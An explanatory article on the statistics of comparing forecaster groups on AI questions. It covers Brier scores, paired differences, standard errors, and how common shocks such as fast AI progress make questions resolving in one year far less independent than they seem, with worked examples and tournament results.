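# Common shocks and effective sample size when AI forecasts resolve in one period

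## How two groups of forecasters are compared on a set of questions

A forecasting comparison is a study of which of two groups gives more accurate probabilities for future events. The groups may be people, computer programs, or one of each. Organisers write a list of questions, collect probabilities before the answers are known, and later score them against what happened. Progress in AI has become a common subject for these studies, partly because people who disagree about where AI is heading want to know whose judgement to trust. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually accurate forecasting record.

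In studies of this kind, many AI questions resolve in the same year and respond to the same developments, so twenty answers may provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones would. This problem affects the standard error, one of the elementary tools usually used to compare forecasters.

### Forecasts and their scores

Each forecasting question has a date and a written rule for deciding the answer. Resolution means applying that rule, and a yes/no question resolves to 1 for yes or 0 for no. The resolution period, often a year, is the time over which a batch of questions resolves.

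A single forecast is hard to judge, because 60% may have been the right probability even if the event didn't happen. Over many questions, a score can separate good probabilities from bad ones. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, certainty in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

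Suppose an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q. The expected Brier score is then

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. It vanishes only when q equals p, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. But the penalty is small. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considers a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on each of a series of coin tosses. On average, that forecaster scores 0.01 worse per question than a rival who knows the true probabilities, while luck moves a single score by about 0.1. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400.

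A group needs one forecast per question, usually the median of its members' probabilities. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored the median forecasts of the general public and of superforecasters in *ForecastBench*, a benchmark that compares language models with people. MacKay points out that the average forecast of a group scores better than its members do on average. If two members say 40% and 80%, their average forecast is 60%. If the answer is yes, the members' squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, while the squared error of the 60% forecast is 0.16. The median isn't guaranteed to do better in this way, but it tends to improve accuracy too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a tournament of 169 experts and superforecasters in which 38 questions had resolved by 2025. It reports that the median forecasts were more accurate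 than individual ones by roughly one standard deviation, while individual experts and individual superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Comparing two groups' medians can therefore give a different result from comparing their typical members.

### The score gap and pairing

Here is an invented example, kept deliberately simple. Twenty yes/no questions about AI resolve in one year. Group A says 60% on every one of them and Group B says 40%. When a question resolves yes, A's Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and B's is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. The score gap on a question is B's score minus A's, so a yes gives +0.20, in A's favour. A no gives −0.20. (Econometricians know the score gap as the loss differential.)

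Sixteen of the twenty resolve yes. Group A's average score is then 0.20, Group B's is 0.32, and the mean score gap is 0.12. When both forecasts are constant, an expansion in *The problem with the Brier score* reduces the mean gap to a function of a single fact about the year, the share s of questions that resolve yes. With these forecasts it is

mean gap = 0.4s − 0.2

Group A leads whenever more than half the questions resolve yes. Nothing else about the year matters.

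Pairing means subtracting the two groups' scores question by question, so both groups must have answered the same questions. Otherwise, a group can look good through luck or its choice of questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that forecasters who pick their own questions can lower their Brier scores by picking easy ones.

Pairing also makes a real difference easier to detect. In Karger and colleagues' 2024 results, the superforecasters' median scored 0.096 (95% confidence interval 0.076 to 0.116) and the public's median scored 0.121 (0.101 to 0.141). The intervals overlap, so on their own they might not convince a reader that the groups differ, but the test on paired differences gave a p-value below 0.001. Most of the width of each interval comes from some questions being much harder than others. Those questions were hard for both groups, so subtracting one group's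 score from the other's on each question removes the shared difficulty. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the limiting case of a forecaster who is always 1% closer to the truth than a rival. Paired differences would detect this advantage, which separate intervals would probably miss. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses paired differences for the same reason.

The algebra is short. For two average scores,

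Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive when the two groups find the same questions hard. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it wherever practicable for comparing language models, since their scores usually do correlate positively.

The invented groups are an exception, because pairing increases the uncertainty. Their forecasts are on opposite sides of 50%, so every question that resolves yes helps A and hurts B by the same amount, and their scores have a correlation of −1. The correct standard error of the difference, with pairing, is 0.037. An analyst who wrongly treated the two sets of scores as unrelated would get 0.026.

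Real comparisons are not always paired. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had last given forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objected to this fixed baseline. Good Judgment has a stake in the result, but the objection is fair, and the institute concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. A spring 2026 tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus was properly paired, with ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answering the same 99 questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring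 Results* put the professionals ahead by 1.25 points per question on a logarithmic score. The professionals won 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and the 95% interval for the professionals' lead ran from −2.37 to 4.87.

### From a mean gap to a p-value

An interval like that one starts from the standard error, which measures how far a mean would typically move if somebody could repeat the exercise with fresh data. Write dᵢ for the score gap on question i, d̄ for the mean gap and n for the number of questions. The standard deviation of the gaps is

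s = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) ]

and, for independent questions, the standard error of the mean is s/√n. In the example sixteen gaps lie 0.08 above the mean and four lie 0.32 below it. The squared distances add up to 0.512; dividing by 19 and taking the root gives a standard deviation of 0.164, and dividing that by √20 gives a standard error of 0.0367.

The t statistic is the mean gap divided by its standard error, or 0.12 / 0.0367 = 3.27. The p-value is the probability of getting a t statistic at least that far from zero, in either direction, if the two groups were equally accurate. For twenty questions, it is about 0.004. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant, so Group A's lead easily meets that standard.

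Two rougher checks support the same conclusion. In this example, equal expected accuracy means that yes and no are equally likely on average, so the analyst can treat the outcomes as coin tosses. Twenty fair tosses split 16–4 or more unevenly about 1.2% of the time, which is higher than 0.4% but still well under 5%. MacKay also gives an upper bound of δ/√n on the standard deviation of two forecasters' mean score difference, where δ is the typical difference between their probabilities. Here the bound is 0.2/√20, or 0.045, and the observed gap is 2.7 times as large.

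All these calculations treat the questions as independent, meaning that the result on one carries no information about luck on another. The assumption enters when the standard deviation is divided by √n. In full, the variance of the mean gap is

Var(d̄) = (1/n²) × [ Σ Var(dᵢ) + Σ Cov(dᵢ, dⱼ) ]

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different questions. Independence makes every covariance zero, and only then does the formula shrink to the familiar variance divided by n. Twenty questions have 20 variances and 380 covariances (each pair counts twice), so the covariances need not be large individually to matter a great deal together. A test that leaves them out is a naive test.

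Entering each of the twenty questions in the spreadsheet twice would leave the mean gap at 0.12 but raise n to 40. The t statistic would rise to about 4.7 and the p-value would fall below 0.0001, even though the duplicates add no information. Real question sets contain milder forms of this duplication. In a 2024 account of its methods, Metaculus gives the example of fifteen questions asking which countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. Many of them resolve yes if the disease spreads, and most resolve no if it stays contained. Switching from the t test to a bootstrap, which builds thousands of artificial data sets by drawing from the observed gaps at random, does not help if the questions are still drawn one at a time.

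### Forecasters, questions and periods

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the study were repeated, so its meaning depends on what would be repeated. A comparison of two groups of forecasters could have come out differently for three reasons.

The result of a comparison depends partly on who happened to take part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey whose participants came mainly through one organisation's newsletter and posts on X, and a different channel would presumably have brought in people with different views. Karger and colleagues had an average of 49 responses per question from the public but only 8 from superforecasters, so chance in recruitment could move the superforecasters' median more than the public's.

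The organisers could also have written different questions. Miller accounts for this by treating a test's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions.

The period could also have gone differently. The same people could have answered the same twenty questions before a year in which a new training method failed or a chip shortage slowed everyone down, and many of the correct answers would have changed.

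If these sources of variation act separately, a simple sketch of the variance of the mean gap is

V(forecasters)/m + V(questions)/n + V(period)/T

with m forecasters in each group, n questions and T periods. Recruiting more people shrinks V(forecasters)/m and leaves the rest alone. Miller works through a close parallel, in which a language model answers each question several times. In his example two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because what remains comes from the choice of questions. A thousand extra recruits would pin down Group A's 60% and Group B's 40% more exactly. Sixteen questions would still have resolved yes.

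The naive standard error of 0.0367 reflects the spread between questions and treats the recruits as fixed. It does not separately account for the period, and with T = 1 there is no second year to compare with the first. Even results from several periods can be hard to interpret. In Metaculus' tournaments, the bots trailed the professionals by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points in the four seasons before the near-tie of spring 2026, but the bots, questions and events all changed between seasons. Metaculus says the true gap could have been about 15 points in all four.

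In the invented example, the twenty questions fall into five clusters of four. A cluster is a set of questions whose score gaps may be correlated. The analyst treats different clusters as independent.

| Cluster | A typical question | Yes answers | Mean score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Will any model pass 90% on a named science test? | 4 of 4 | +0.20 |
| Mathematics | Will an AI system prove a named conjecture? | 4 of 4 | +0.20 |
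| Coding agents | Will an agent finish a named week-long software task? | 4 of 4 | +0.20 |
| Compute and spending | Will a company report a training run above a stated size? | 3 of 4 | +0.10 |
| Adoption | Will a stated share of firms report using AI daily? | 1 of 4 | −0.10 |

All twelve questions about benchmarks, mathematics and coding resolved yes in the same year, and a single run of faster progress could explain them all. Group A gained 0.20 over Group B on each one because it had said 60% where Group B said 40%. The t test treated all twenty results, including these twelve, as independent evidence. If the twelve share a cause, the test's p-value of 0.004 may be too low.

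## Why many AI questions are settled by the same development

A driver is an underlying quantity that influences the outcomes of many questions. One driver is the pace of scaling. As developers train larger models with more computing power, scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science all tend to rise. If a driver moves as everyone expected, the forecasts already allow for it. A common shock is an unexpected movement in a driver, and it pushes many outcomes the same way in one period.

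Common shocks make lopsided results much more likely. If the twelve questions about benchmarks, mathematics and coding in the invented example were independent and each had an even chance, the chance that all of them would resolve yes would be 1 in 4,096. Now suppose that AI progress is fast in half of all years and slow in the other half, and that each question has a 90% chance of resolving yes in a fast year and a 10% chance in a slow one. Each question still has an even chance overall, but all twelve resolve yes in 28% of fast years, and so in about 14% of all years.

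### Four routes to joint resolution

Questions can resolve together because they share an underlying cause, are affected by the same model release, cover different thresholds or dates for the same quantity, or close on the same day. Most sets of AI questions probably include all four kinds of link.

Computing power, algorithms and investment are the broadest drivers. They affect one another, since investment pays for chips and researchers, and better models attract more investment. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes first-hand how one driver can affect many forecasts. In early 2025 Todd, a writer on AI who later joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, was unsure whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between that trend and the older one. The faster trend continued,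 and forecasts on different subjects turned out too low for the same reason.

A model release can settle several questions in a day. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* starts with the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, when Google published a table in which the model had the best score on nineteen varied benchmarks. A new record doesn't necessarily settle a question, but question writers often set thresholds a little above the current record, and those are the thresholds a strong release is most likely to cross. Release timing also adds luck that has little to do with the underlying pace of progress. If a developer holds a finished model back for three months of safety testing, the public scores it would have raised stay where they were during that time.

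When questions are nested, a yes on one logically implies a yes on others. A model that passes 90% on a test has also passed 80%, and an event that happens by 2027 has also happened by 2030. Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Questions about whether it would pass 90% by the end of 2026, 2028 and 2030 would all have resolved yes because of that one result.

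The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose the harder of two nested events has probability a and the easier one has probability b. The correlation between their outcomes is

√[ a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a)) ]

Two nested questions with probabilities of 40% and 60% have a correlation of 0.67, even before accounting for any driver. With probabilities of 10% and 90%, the correlation is only 0.11, because the final figure will probably land between the two thresholds. Forecasters also have to keep nested answers consistent. Group A's habit of answering 60% to everything would make no sense here, since giving 60% to both reaching 80% and reaching 90% leaves no chance of a score in between.

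When forecasting questions are nested, one surprise can cause several errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous list in mathematics, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the survey had included separate questions about 2030, 2040 and 2050, a single valid proof would settle all three.

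Finally, organisers often close a whole batch of questions on the same date, such as 31 December. Whether something happens by a given date depends partly on speed, so if the whole industry runs two months late, many questions that would have resolved yes can resolve no, even though every event happens by the following March. Questions with the same closing date are also exposed to the same news. If forecasters answer everything in January and everything closes in December, a surprise in June can affect all of the outcomes after the forecasts have been made.

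### The common factor in benchmark scores

Most of the quantitative evidence for a shared driver comes from comparing AI models with one another. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated rank correlations between 15 benchmarks to measure how similarly they order the models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

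Researchers had found this pattern earlier with principal component analysis, which computes weighted sums of the scores, called components, that account for as much of the variation among models as possible. If one component accounts for most of it, a single number per model is almost as informative as the full table of scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that three components covered about 97% of the variance. The largest was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which they called general capability. The second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each family of models, the components rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which ties the common factor to one of the drivers.

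Later data sets are larger and less tidy. In Epoch AI's analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, the first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its weights are positive and fairly similar. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 97% for three components, because the analysis used different benchmarks and filled in many missing scores from those of similar models. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. Models score high on it if they are strong at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models have the five highest scores, hence the name "Claudiness". Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares the common factor to general intelligence in psychology, where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Across 39 models released between 2019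 and 2025, all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for rating the abilities a task demands, notes that one 2023 study found three factors and another found one. It attributes such disagreements to changes in the models researchers test and to benchmark sets that cover too few kinds of task. Studies repeatedly find a large first factor, but its exact share depends a good deal on the data.

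Epoch AI has built a measure on the assumption that one factor is enough. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying model, in which each AI model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and an S-shaped curve links the two:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here k sets how steep the curve is. With k = 1, a one-unit rise in capability lifts the score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark whose difficulty matched the model's old capability. On a benchmark five units harder, the same rise lifts the score from 0.7% to only 1.8%. A common shock therefore moves some benchmarks far more than others. Organisers want uncertain questions, so they tend to choose benchmarks and thresholds that models can nearly reach, which makes their questions especially sensitive to the shock.

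The S-shape can also lead forecasters to make the same reasoning errors. Todd admits overlooking that, on a curve like this, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who extends the early scores in a straight line will be too low on every new benchmark at once. Estimates of benchmark difficulty can also make forecasts too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models have yet done well on them.

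Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why one factor dominates. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability underlies performance on all kinds of tasks. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Claudiness slightly supports the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The two explanations imply different shocks for a forecasting comparison. Under the deep explanation, one new training method could raise every score. Under the contingent one, a technical advance might improve scores only in its own subject, but a collapse in investment would still slow progress in every subject.

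### From correlated scores to correlated surprises

This evidence doesn't directly show that forecasts go wrong together. A correlation across models describes how strong models differ from weak ones, while the standard error of a forecasting comparison depends on how far outcomes depart from expectations. Forecasters already expect next year's models to be better at nearly everything, so the correlation could reflect improvements they have already predicted.

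Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of its general capability and a part specific to that benchmark. Among past models, capability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the benchmark-specific part has a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between scores on two benchmarks is then 10² / (10² + 3²), or 0.92. Forecasters anticipate the general trend, so they typically miss next year's capability by only 2 points, but their typical error on the benchmark-specific part is still 3 points. The correlation between their errors on the two benchmarks is therefore 2² / (2² + 3²), or 0.31. If they typically miss capability by 6 points, the correlation rises to 0.80.

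Turning scores into yes/no answers weakens the correlation again. If two questions each have an even chance of resolving yes and the surprises follow a normal distribution, a correlation of r between the surprises becomes (2/π) × arcsin(r) between the answers. The 0.31 falls to 0.20 and the 0.80 falls to 0.59. So the same 0.92 on a leaderboard can go with fairly weak or quite strong dependence between the answers, depending on how well people foresaw the trend.

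Correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with results from 2019 to 2025 will correlate strongly with almost any other benchmark covering the same years, because models released that far apart rank the same way on nearly everything. For models released within a few months of each other, the correlations could be low even if an unexpected jump next year would raise every score.

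Forecasts that people have already scored are better evidence. Todd's review of the previous 18 months includes several that missed in the same direction, by being too low. Todd predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters also expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, meaning an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

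A common shock seems to have caused these errors. But Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and they all come from one period of unusually fast progress, so nobody could use them to estimate the typical correlation between surprises. That estimate would require forecasts from several periods, including some in which progress was slower than expected.

### Questions with other drivers

Some questions about AI depend much less on what the models can do. For example, whether a legislature passes an AI law depends on elections, lobbying and the parliamentary calendar. Fast progress might speed up a law by alarming people, or delay it if politicians fear falling behind other countries, so it is unclear whether AI progress and legislation are positively or negatively correlated.

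Adoption depends on employers' budgets, staff training and the time firms take to change how they work. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller surprise than the FrontierMath result. Most also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026, although AI exceeded their forecasts for mathematics and programming during the same months.

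Revenue depends partly on capabilities, because better models sell better, but also on prices, competition and the state of the economy. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. A forecaster could therefore be too pessimistic about capabilities and too optimistic about revenue in the same year.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked about a wider range of subjects over its waves. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a wave with questions on technology companies' valuations, their hiring and the building of very large data centres. Interest rates affect valuations, and the supply of electricity limits data centres, so a set that includes such questions should be less exposed to a single shock than a set of benchmark questions. These drivers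 aren't fully separate from AI progress, since investors pay for data centres partly because they expect better models.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's 169-person tournament mentioned earlier, shows how differently a comparison can turn out when the driver changes. It ran from June to October 2022, with experts from fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether short-run accuracy helps identify whose long-run forecasts to believe.

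Experts and superforecasters gave very different long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe, whether or not it caused extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first worked alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that they then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and that the organisers later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate. Accuracy prizes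 covered questions about 2024 and 2030. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion. The two groups' forecasts therefore remained distinct enough to compare.

The experts were an unusual sample. Readers commenting on the 2023 announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also quoted the full report's finding that about 42% of experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is particularly interested in existential risk. The figure for superforecasters was 9%.

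By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and that the difference was not statistically significant. Members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant.

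Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Questions about unlikely events add to the count but do little to separate the groups' scores. If one group forecasts 1%, the other forecasts 3% and the event does not happen, their scores differ by 0.0008.

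The institute does not explain in its summary of the results whether its significance tests allowed for dependence between questions. The groups were much further apart on the four AI questions. Three of these questions concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened. In the last column, the experts replace Group A, so a positive gap favours the experts.

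| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | +0.205 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | +0.299 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | +0.319 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | +0.119 |

The score gaps are illustrative and don't come from the tournament's own scoring. They treat each outcome as a yes/no event that happened, although participants had forecast the year of the Olympiad medal, for instance. For MATH, the experts' Brier score is (0.214 − 1)² = 0.618 and the superforecasters' is (0.093 − 1)² = 0.823. Defining the events after the fact is a little unfair to the superforecasters, because the group that gave the higher probability is bound to score better.

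The four gaps average about 0.24. Their standard deviation is 0.092, which gives a naive standard error of 0.092/√4, or 0.046, and a t statistic of about 5.1. Even with only four questions, the p-value is about 0.015, below the 0.05 threshold, so an analyst could report that experts were significantly better than superforecasters at forecasting AI.

But all four outcomes may come from one shock, namely that language models improved much faster than people expected in 2022. Participants made their last updates on 31 October of that year, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Subtracting one group's score from the other's did not cancel the shock, because the experts had given all four outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters had. If progress had been slow and none of the four events had happened, the same forecasts would have put the superforecasters ahead by an average of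 0.063.

If the four events could only happen or fail together, the experts' forecasts were better on average as long as the chance of the fast outcome was above about 21%. The four yes answers would then be a single draw from that chance. This assumption is extreme. Winning the Olympiad medal may have required advances in long chains of reasoning that a reading test did not, so the number of separate surprises could be two or three, rather than the four that the naive test assumes.

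The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, but this time their optimism made their medians less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

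The AI and climate experts were presumably mostly different people, so their greater optimism about technology needn't come from personal temperament. Specialists may expect more of their own field. This optimism helped the experts on all four AI outcomes and hurt them on both climate ones. The two climate results may also share a cause, since high energy costs would hold back both hydrogen and carbon capture. If so, the six results reflect perhaps two shocks, one favouring each group.

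## When a shared shock changes the gap between two groups and when it cancels

Pairing removes the difficulty that two groups share, but it removes a common shock only when the shock reduces both groups' accuracy by the same amount. If neither group foresaw how fast AI would improve, and both lost the same amount of accuracy as a result, subtracting one score from the other should leave only the difference in skill. But if the groups gave different forecasts, their forecasts were at different distances from the outcome, so the shock usually reduces one group's accuracy more.

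### The score gap as a straight line

Suppose Group A's forecast on a yes/no question is a, Group B's is b, and the outcome y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score gap is

(b − y)² − (a − y)² = (a − b)(2y − a − b)

Multiplying out the left side gives b² − 2by + y² − a² + 2ay − y². As *The problem with the Brier score* points out, the two y² terms cancel because both groups face the same outcome. The terms −2by and 2ay cancel only if a equals b. The gap is therefore a straight line in y with a slope of 2(a − b), so a yes instead of a no shifts it by twice the disagreement, in favour of the group that gave the higher probability.

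If A forecasts 80% and B forecasts 70%, A's Brier score is 0.64 if the event doesn't happen and 0.04 if it does, a difference of 0.60. B's scores are 0.49 and 0.09, a difference of 0.40. The gap, B's score minus A's, changes by only 0.20, from −0.15 to +0.05, so pairing removes much of the outcome's effect. In the invented example, with forecasts of 60% and 40%, the two scores change by 0.20 in opposite directions, so the gap changes by 0.40.

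A smaller swing doesn't make the result more trustworthy, because the factor (a − b) multiplies the whole gap, including any real advantage. If the groups had forecast 55% and 45%, every gap in the example would have been half as large. The mean gap would have fallen from 0.12 to 0.06 and the naive standard error would also have halved, leaving the t statistic at 3.27.

### How two score gaps move together

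Once the forecasts are fixed, only the outcomes can vary. For two questions with gaps d₁ and d₂, therefore,

Cov(d₁, d₂) = 4(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂) Cov(y₁, y₂)

Turning this covariance into a correlation removes the sizes of the disagreements but keeps their signs. If the same group gave the higher probability on both questions, the two gaps have the same correlation as the two outcomes. If A was higher on one and B on the other, the correlation has the same size but the opposite sign. If the groups agree on a question, its gap is always zero, so the shock can't affect the comparison through that question.

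The earlier illustration had an equal mix of fast years, when each question had a 90% chance of resolving yes, and slow years, when it had a 10% chance. Any two outcomes in the same year therefore have a correlation of 0.64. Suppose there are twenty such questions, and on each one group forecasts 60% and the other 40%, but A is not always the group that forecasts 60%. The groups are equally accurate over the long run. The table shows what happens in a single year.

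| Questions on which A says 60% | Expected mean gap, fast year | Expected mean gap, slow year | Standard deviation of the mean gap across years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | +0.16 | −0.16 | 0.162 |
| 15 of 20 | +0.08 | −0.08 | 0.084 |
| 10 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.027 |

If the outcomes were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.045 in every row. When A is higher on all twenty questions, the true standard deviation is 0.162, more than three times as large, and even 2,000 such questions would reduce it only to 0.160. When the disagreements are evenly split, the standard deviation is below 0.045, because a fast year helps A on ten questions and hurts A equally on the other ten.

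A formula can leave out this variation and still be correct for the quantity it estimates. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, derive a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasters' average losses. For each question, they multiply the squared slope of the gap by p(1 − p), where p is the event's actual probability, and then average the results. The formula has no covariance terms because it estimates the difference in accuracy given the events' actual probabilities. In a fast year those probabilities are all 90%, so for the first row of the table the interval would narrow around +0.16 as questions accumulated. In a slow year it would narrow around −0.16. Both intervals would be correct for their own year, although the groups are equally accurate over fast and slow years together.

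### Switching to another score

None of this depends on squaring the errors. A yes/no outcome has only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so every score of a yes/no forecast is linear in the outcome. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, write the difference between two forecasts' scores in this way for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the logarithmic score as y log(p) + (1 − y) log(1 − p), where higher is better. A's lead over B is then ln(a/b) after a yes and ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] after a no. The slope is the difference between these two values:

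ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[b/(1 − b)]

This is positive whenever a is greater than b, so two leads are correlated in the same direction as under the Brier score.

The rule also holds for every strictly proper score, meaning a score on which forecasters get the best expected result only by stating the true probability. Suppose A's forecast, a, is higher than B's forecast, b. A's expected lead over B is a linear function of the true probability. It is positive when the true probability is a, because A has stated it exactly, and negative when the true probability is b, because B has. The lead therefore rises with the true probability, so a shock that makes yes more likely always helps the group with the higher forecast.

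The choice of score affects which questions contribute most to a shock's effect on the gap. Serafini and colleagues note that the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between forecasts, while the logarithmic score takes account of the relative difference. Suppose A gives an unlikely event 3% and B gives it 1%. Changing the outcome from no to yes moves the Brier gap between them by 0.04, compared with 0.40 if their forecasts were 60% and 40%. Under the logarithmic score, the same change moves the gap by 1.12 for the unlikely event and 0.81 for the 60–40 question. A burst of progress that makes several unlikely events happen at once may therefore decide a comparison under the logarithmic score while barely affecting one under the Brier score.

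### Numerical forecasts and exposure

Some questions ask for a number, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of the year. Econometricians often describe the errors in such forecasts with a factor model, which splits each error into a shared part and a separate part. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, use one to justify their tests for comparing two forecasters. With a single common shock and no constant bias, it is

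error = exposure × shock + idiosyncratic error

The error is the outcome minus the forecast. Exposure, which econometricians call the factor loading, is how strongly a forecaster's errors respond to the shock. If the shock is 10 points and the exposure is 0.6, the shock adds 6 points to the error. The idiosyncratic error is the part of the error specific to a single question.

Write f for the shock, λ for exposure and u for idiosyncratic error, with subscripts for the two groups. The score gap, now B's squared error minus A's, is

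(λ_B² − λ_A²)f² + 2f(λ_B u_B − λ_A u_A) + u_B² − u_A²

When the exposures are equal, the squared shock disappears and the gap is

2λf(u_B − u_A) + u_B² − u_A²

The first term still contains the shock, multiplied by the difference between the groups' idiosyncratic errors. If that difference is positive on some questions and negative on others, the term averages out.

For example, two benchmarks would both have ended the year at 60 without a shock. Group A forecast 58 on the first and 62 on the second, and group B forecast 56 and 64. A would have missed by 2 points each time and B by 4, so the gap in squared error would have been 16 − 4 = 12 on each question. A 10-point shock lifts both results to 70. On the first benchmark, A misses by 12 and B by 14, so the gap is 196 − 144 = 52. On the second, A misses by 8 and B by 6, so the gap is 36 − 64 = −28. The mean gap is still 12. The objection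 about pairing is correct here, since the shock made both groups' average scores much worse without changing the average difference between them.

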